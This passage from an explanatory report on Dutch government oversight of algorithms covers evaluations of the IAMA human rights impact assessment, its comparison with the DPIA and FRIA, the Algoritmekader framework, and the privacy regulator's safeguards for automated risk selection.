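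Teams also tended to judge effects from the organisation's viewpoint when they should have used the citizen's. This is the most damaging weakness because it can bias the assessment before the team weighs the effects. The municipality in the example could truthfully write that its original model triples the number of errors found, without mentioning who is reviewed unnecessarily. Bringing different disciplines together did not solve this. Respondents said group discussion worked fairly well for the earlier parts but was less useful for Part 4, where people soon reasoned from their own position.

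Lack of expertise explains part of the problem. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford outside specialist advice. The privacy assessments the researchers received were all reasonable to excellent. Organisations have done those for longer and can turn to the privacy regulator for guidance, but they had few guidelines for human rights. Hiring a facilitator did not reliably help, since facilitators mostly managed the sessions, not the content.

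Most organisations found the IAMA better suited to algorithms still in development. When they assessed one already in use, they felt they were catching up on overdue maintenance, often without the people who had built the algorithm. An IAMA took from one week to a year and a half.

The study has clear limits. Only five of the dozens of organisations the ministry approached responded. They may have been those most confident in their work, so typical IAMAs may well be worse. The study covered only 70 answers to Part 4, about 25 of which were incomplete. The researchers assessed whether answers matched the questions and each other, but could not check whether they were true. All ten forms used the 2021 version of the IAMA.

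Blijden and colleagues also found that a poorly completed form could still have started a useful discussion. All five organisations reported that the IAMA had helped them discuss the ethics of an algorithm, which they had done much less or not at all before. This benefit serves only one of the tool's two purposes, because a citizen, judge or auditor who did not take part in the discussion has only the form. It is also unclear how often the discussion changes anything. The researchers planned to ask whether an organisation had ever decided against an algorithm after an IAMA, but they report no answers.

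### What version 2 changed

The second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, after the evaluators had finished their draft. It moves most of the explanation into a separate document and adds a fifth part, in which the team lists the interests that the algorithm serves and harms, weighs them and writes advice on whether to use it. The responsible official or politician then decides, and must consciously accept or reject any remaining risks. The evaluators had noticed that it was not always clear how an IAMA should feed into a decision, and Part 5 resolves this.

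Part 4 has changed the most, growing from 7 questions to 16. A lawyer first checks the AI Act, privacy law, equal treatment law, other legislation and relevant court rulings. The team answers the open questions about seriousness, effectiveness and necessity only if these sources do not settle whether the interference is justified. This suits organisations without much human rights expertise, since applying an existing rule is easier than weighing rights from scratch. It also makes the lawyer indispensable, which is a difficulty for a small municipality that doesn't have one with the right knowledge.

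The new version has 68 numbered questions and three closing tasks, up from 57 questions in 2021, although Gerards and colleagues describe it as streamlined. A team assessing simple decision rules can skip the four questions on how a self-learning model was trained, and another nine if the law settles Part 4. That leaves 55 questions, almost as many as in the earlier version. Part 2, where users complained most about repetition, shrank from 23 questions to 18. The makers recommend a group of four to seven people and suggest about five hours of sessions, plus the lawyer's research.

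Several changes address weaknesses that the evaluators found. The team now records responsibilities separately for development, use and maintenance. Six of the ten older forms were incomplete on this subject. The explanatory document describes different forms of bias, with examples. Part 3 has separate questions on who the algorithm affects, what harm it may do them and whether they have a say. The makers also list outside groups, such as citizens' representatives, as possible participants in the first four parts, while the 2021 version suggested them for only one.

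Version 2 still has some problems. It has no pre-scan, although both studies recommended one, and it contains editing errors. The instructions rank section 4.6 among the most important, but Part 4 ends at 4.5. The question about harm to people refers the team back to the public values that the algorithm may benefit instead of those it may damage. A careful facilitator will notice this mistake, but it occurs in a part of the assessment where teams already tend to overlook the citizen.

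### The difference from a DPIA and a FRIA

A DPIA cannot replace an IAMA, because an algorithm can handle personal data lawfully and still treat people unfairly or make a decision hard to contest. When an algorithm needs both assessments, the answers partly overlap. Under version 2, the team should pause the IAMA, carry out the DPIA and then add its main results to the IAMA.

A FRIA is closer to the IAMA because it also covers harm from sources other than data processing, but it applies only to high-risk AI systems.

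| | IAMA | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Effects of an algorithm on all fundamental rights | Risks from processing personal data | Risks to fundamental rights from a high-risk AI system |
| When | Impactful algorithms and high-risk AI systems | Risky processing, with or without an algorithm | Before a public body, or a private provider of public services, first uses the system |
| Legal duty | No | Yes, under EU privacy law | Yes, under Article 27 of the AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply |

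Version 2 of the IAMA can very probably serve as a FRIA. Article 27 requires a description of six things: the process in which the organisation uses the system, how long and how often it uses it, the groups affected, the specific risks of harm to them, human oversight, and the measures to be taken if a risk materialises, including complaints procedures. Version 2 covers all six and marks the corresponding questions with an icon. The main uncertainty is the official questionnaire that the EU's AI Office is developing, which did not exist when Gerards and colleagues wrote version 2. A public body may have to transfer its IAMA answers to that questionnaire.

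The answer is less certain for version 1, which its makers wrote before the AI Act existed. They say organisations need not redo completed forms, but an organisation that wants to rely on an old form for a high-risk system should still check it against the six requirements.

A FRIA cannot replace an IAMA as easily. Most of the six requirements match questions in Parts 1 and 3, and none explicitly includes the comparison with milder means that decided the welfare example. An organisation could therefore meet all six without doing the part of the IAMA that it finds hardest. The FRIA also does not cover impactful algorithms outside the high-risk class. By the benefits agency's own 2025 count, it would not have to do any FRIAs.

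### Parliament's requests and the unpublished assessments

In 2022 the Tweede Kamer passed a motion asking the government to make an IAMA compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A 2023 motion asked the government to require central government to register all high-risk algorithms and assess them with the IAMA.

The cabinet agreed to less. According to Straatman and colleagues, its position is that all new high-risk AI and algorithms that the government develops must undergo a human rights assessment, for which ministries can use the IAMA or a comparable instrument. The commitment does not cover older algorithms, and no law requires an IAMA. Most of the organisations that Blijden and colleagues interviewed had no clear rule for when to start one and often decided case by case.

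A ministry with a good method of its own gains little from switching, so it is reasonable to let organisations choose their own instrument. Letting them choose which algorithms to assess is harder to defend, because an organisation may skip the assessment for a system that would get a poor result, and outsiders would not know.

Publication could reveal such gaps. In 2023 Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for digitalisation, promised the Eerste Kamer (the upper house) that human rights assessments of government AI would be carried out, repeated and published. The cabinet took the weaker position that organisations *can* publish the results in the Algorithm Register. Few seem to do so. The register's impact assessment field is often empty, and the five organisations in the evaluation shared their forms only on condition of anonymity. Data School's *Algoritmes in Actie* (2026), a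 booklet of cases assessed with the IAMA, gives outsiders some examples, but it does not replace publishing each assessment.

Organisations have a legitimate objection to publication, since an IAMA can contain confidential information. That justifies removing passages, or publishing a summary of the affected rights, the alternatives considered and the final decision. Blijden and colleagues suggest turning good IAMAs into edited examples for others to learn from. This would help organisations, which told the researchers they did not know what a good answer in Part 4 looks like. But it would not fulfil the promise to the Eerste Kamer, because a selection of the best assessments would not inform citizens about the algorithm that ranked their own file.

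## The Algoritmekader: one framework for all the rules

A team that fills in an IAMA also has to know which laws apply to its algorithm. Gerards and colleagues refer teams to the Algoritmekader for the main legal requirements and other useful tools. The Interior Ministry set up this framework because the rules and tools were scattered across many laws, guides and checklists.

### From scattered guides to one website

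In 2023 a civil servant who wanted to keep an algorithm from discriminating could use a guide to "non-discrimination by design", the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework for risk profiles, or the IAMA. The Court of Audit and the Government Audit Service each had their own criteria for checking algorithms. The legal duties came from privacy, administrative and equal treatment law, and partly different privacy rules applied to the police.

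The ministry first brought this material together in the *Implementatiekader 'Verantwoorde inzet van algoritmen'* (2023), a 40-page draft dated 30 June. It has seven themes, taken from EU ethics guidelines: human control, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Under each theme, the draft lists norms, the risk behind each norm and measures to reduce that risk. For example, one norm is an appropriate degree of human control, which addresses the risk that users cannot make well-founded decisions of their own. The measures include choosing whether a person takes part in every decision, monitors a largely automatic process, or keeps overall control with the power to override the outcome.

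An asterisk marks the norms and measures that the law already requires, and the rest are recommendations, so the framework creates no new duties. Following it does not prove compliance with the law. The ministry warned that the draft was not a checklist, that its measures often do not lead directly to compliance, and that users must work out for themselves which additional duties apply.

In 2024 the ministry renamed the framework and turned it into a website. It develops the site in a public code repository and uses feedback from users and regulators, according to *The Dutch legal framework for algorithms*. State Secretary Szabó (2025) told the Eerste Kamer that the site combines legislation, measures, practical examples and tools, and lets users view the rules for each phase of an algorithm's life.

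Szabó was reporting on a promise to the upper house that government would regularly evaluate algorithmic decision-making for unwanted effects and include this in the framework. He considered the promise fulfilled because the framework shows in which phases an organisation has to test. That fulfils the second half of the promise, but he gave no information on whether organisations carry out the evaluations.

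### One requirement, from the law to daily practice

The duty to carry out a DPIA shows how a law, a measure, a tool and a phase fit together. The details come from the Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a June 2026 letter to parliament.

The legal source is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, together with a 2019 Dutch list of the kinds of processing that always need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The list includes automated risk selection with personal data. The measure is to carry out the assessment. The ministry offers a pre-scan and a model for the DPIA itself. It updated both in 2025 and put them online as forms, which are still test versions.

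An organisation is legally required to complete the DPIA before it starts processing the data, so the work belongs in the early phases of problem analysis and design. The DPIA comes up again in the monitoring and management phase, because the ministry recommends reviewing it every three years even if the processing has not changed.

### The regulator's five safeguards for risk selection

Automated risk selection is a harder case because the law on it was unclear until recently. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or other significant effects on a person. Dutch law makes an exception for public bodies, unless the decision is based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

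In March 2024 the state's lawyer advised that selecting someone for a manual check could probably affect that person significantly. If so, many selection tools might have been illegal without a specific law, and members of parliament asked for a list of these tools. The government consulted the privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which replied in October with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024).

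The regulator reads "profiling" broadly. An agency is profiling if it selects tax returns above a certain amount because errors are more common there, but not if it selects them because a different statutory rate applies above that amount, since it is then only applying the law to a fact. An agency that marks 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99% as low risk.

But the regulator concluded that an ordinary check does not normally affect people significantly, even if it takes some of their time or makes an error more likely to come to light. An agency may therefore use risk selection without a specific law if it meets certain conditions. The Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) reduces these conditions to five. It also describes what public service agencies reported about their practice in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van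 geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025).

| Safeguard | Practice that agencies reported |
|---|---|
| Investigate and prevent discrimination beforehand | First steps, but no structural testing |
| Test for discrimination periodically | First steps, but no structural testing |
| Legal effects only after meaningful human intervention | A member of staff always handles the file before any decision |
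| No other significant effects on the person | Agencies do not store or share the selections |
| The person can learn of the selection if a decision follows | Decisions do not mention it, though some agencies are working on this |

The Ministerie van BZK concluded from these answers that there were no signs of a breach of Article 22. The evidence for this is thin, because the agencies were describing their own work and the ministry itself warned that the study was limited and did not give a complete picture. The presence of a staff member also does not satisfy the third safeguard on its own. The regulator requires that this person know how the selection works and understand how it influences the eventual decision, so that they can judge whether it was right in the specific case.

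The fourth safeguard matters because a risk label can outlast the check it was made for. If an agency automatically stores or shares the result for other purposes, the regulator considers a significant effect likely, and the agency then needs a specific law with its own protections.

### What the government did with the advice

In December 2024 the Ministeries van BZK, Justitie en Veiligheid en Financiën (2024) promised to include the advice in the Algoritmekader. They saw no need for new legislation. They also declined to make the separate list that parliament had requested, because the work would have fallen to the same people who fill the Algorithm Register and carry out risk analyses. They relied on the register for the overview instead. The workload argument is reasonable, but any algorithm missing from the register will also be missing from the overview.

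The framework now has a separate page on automated risk selection. After a motion by Van Nispen, the ministry also added a recommendation to investigate how a selection influences the staff who handle the file. Someone who knows that a computer has flagged a file may look harder for a fault. The motion asked for "blind" assessment where possible, but this conflicts with the ministries' 2024 position that the official should check whether the assumption behind the selection holds in the individual case. An official who doesn't know why the file was selected cannot do that.

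The June 2026 response added four lines of work. The ministry would connect risk selection to existing projects, such as filling the register and making the framework auditable. It would study the legal questions of when a specific law would still protect citizens better and when agencies may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for discrimination. It would also develop better tests and help agencies share knowledge.

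The tests are the most concrete part. An agency often cannot check whether its algorithm selects people with a migration background more often, because it does not hold that information. The government's economic research bureau CPB, Statistics Netherlands (CBS) and the benefits agency UWV developed the Selectivity Scan (Selectiviteitsscan) for such cases. It links the agency's selections to data at CBS and shows inequalities without giving the agency access to anyone's sensitive data. It can also show inequalities when people make the selections, so an agency can compare the algorithm with the method it would otherwise use. The developers have tried it on one UWV algorithm, and in June the ministry was still investigating what would be needed to offer it to the whole government.

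One of the legal questions has since been partly answered. The privacy regulator told the Finance Ministry that the Tax Administration may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data to check for discrimination (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*).

### Eight organisations and a framework most of them hardly knew

The Government Audit Service examined how the framework works in practice at eight central government organisations, including the Tax Administration, UWV and the Child Care and Protection Board. It published the results in October 2026 alongside its study of register entries. According to Gemeente.nu, six of the eight had hardly known the framework beforehand. Staff who develop and manage algorithms found it too complex and not very accessible, and the auditors concluded that it existed mainly "on paper".

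The sample is as limited as the register study's, but the Tax Administration and UWV are large agencies that depend heavily on automation. If their staff find the framework too complex, small municipalities will probably find it difficult too.

Only three of the eight organisations could largely substantiate that their algorithm complied with the GDPR. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the other five fell short even if they did not violate anyone's privacy. Only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Without such indicators, an organisation cannot tell whether an algorithm works well enough to justify its effects on people. Many IAMAs also fall short on this point.

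The auditors found that the framework concentrates on AI and contains less about other algorithms, such as automated risk selection. The ministry had already reported including the regulator's safeguards, so a separate page does not seem to have been enough. The imbalance affects much of what government uses, because many selection tools are simple rules that the AI Act does not cover.

To make the framework easier to use, the auditors proposed a decision tree that would show an organisation which requirements apply, based on the algorithm's type and current phase. They also wanted a closer fit with the DPIA, the AI Act and BIO2.0, the government's baseline for information security. Gemeente.nu presents these proposals as the ministry's plans for improving the framework, which suggests that the ministry accepts them.

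A decision tree would address the complaint about complexity, since most users need only a fraction of the rules. The site could already sort rules by phase, so most of the gain has to come from the question about type. That question is hard to answer for risk selection. In June the Ministerie van BZK acknowledged that agencies do not always recognise their own tools as risk selection, because they find it hard to tell selection with profiling from selection without it. If the tree asks "Do you use risk selection?", some agencies will wrongly answer no and never see the safeguards. A better question would be whether the algorithm selects files because of an assumption about the people concerned, as in the regulator's example of the tax returns.

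### The plan for an auditable framework

State Secretary Van Marum declined to propose a legal duty to register algorithms and offered an auditable framework as part of the alternative. The Ministerie van BZK (2025) explained that government and parliament wanted the framework to show whether an organisation complies with the rules. It asked the CIP, a government centre for information security and privacy, to develop suitable norms with the IT auditing profession. An independent auditor would then test an organisation's systems, processes and controls against those norms and issue a statement that councils and regulators could use.

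Under the plan, an audit would give councillors an independent judgment, whereas the register lets them read only what the organisation has written about itself. An audit finding would also have more force than a finding that a register entry is missing, because many of the framework's requirements are legal duties. If an auditor reports that a required DPIA does not exist, the privacy regulator can act.

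The framework is hard to turn into audit norms because the ministry did not write it for that purpose. An auditor needs norms that an organisation either meets or fails. "Carry out a DPIA before use" is such a norm, but "an appropriate degree of human control" is not until someone decides what counts as appropriate and what evidence proves it. The makers of the norms also have to decide whether to include recommendations. If they do, an organisation can fail the audit without breaking any law, but an audit without recommendations will miss much of what the framework advises.

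*Toekomstverkenning consortium publieke controle op algoritmes* (Nouws, 2022), an older assessment from Delft University of Technology, evaluated four instruments, one of which was also called "algoritmekader". That instrument was a governance guide, *Handreiking governance voor een verantwoorde toepassing van algoritmen* (Wierenga, Verbeek and colleagues, 2022), not the ministry's framework, so Nouws's criticisms do not apply directly to the current website. He also judged the instruments as designs, before organisations had used them much.

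One of Nouws's points still matters for the audit plan. Under the guide, an organisation had to return to earlier steps after a "substantial change" to an algorithm, but each organisation could decide what that meant. He warned that a narrow, technical reading would greatly weaken the guide. Under such a reading, for example, an organisation could start using an algorithm's output for a different policy without returning to earlier steps, because the software had not changed. The regulator's demand for "periodic" tests raises the same problem, because an auditor cannot call a test overdue if nobody has set an interval.

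He also argued that instruments alone are not enough, and that public control depends on what people decide with the information they receive. Public bodies were already struggling to explain technical design choices to elected politicians. A council that does not understand an audit statement may just note that the algorithm passed. If the council does understand it, it learns whether the organisation followed the norms, but it must still decide whether it wants the algorithm at all.

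The 2026 audit supports the ministry's plan but also shows that it is premature. It took outside auditors to establish that most of the organisations could not show that they complied, which is a good argument for regular audits. But if the ministry makes the present framework the standard, organisations will have to prove that they follow a document that their staff barely know and find too complex. They could easily respond by producing files just to satisfy the auditor. It would be more sensible to simplify the framework first and begin with a short list of norms for the algorithms that affect people most. The five safeguards would be a good starting list, once the ministry has defined terms such as "periodic".

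An auditor also needs to know who is responsible for an algorithm. In the study of register entries, the auditors found one organisation that records responsibilities for each algorithm instead of only for the organisation as a whole. This takes more work but brings accountability closer to the people who use the algorithm.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the new cabinet to invest in the Algoritmekader. It also pointed out that agentic AI, which carries out tasks with more autonomy, requires new control measures. If the ministry has to add those from the same budget, simple selection rules may get even less attention.

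In June 2026 the Ministerie van BZK left any structural funding for the safeguards to the budget negotiations and asked agencies to work out how much capacity they need. But Reijner (2026) reports in *Frustraties in de Commissie Digitale Zaken* that the cabinet had no extra money to offer at a committee debate on digital government on 30 September.
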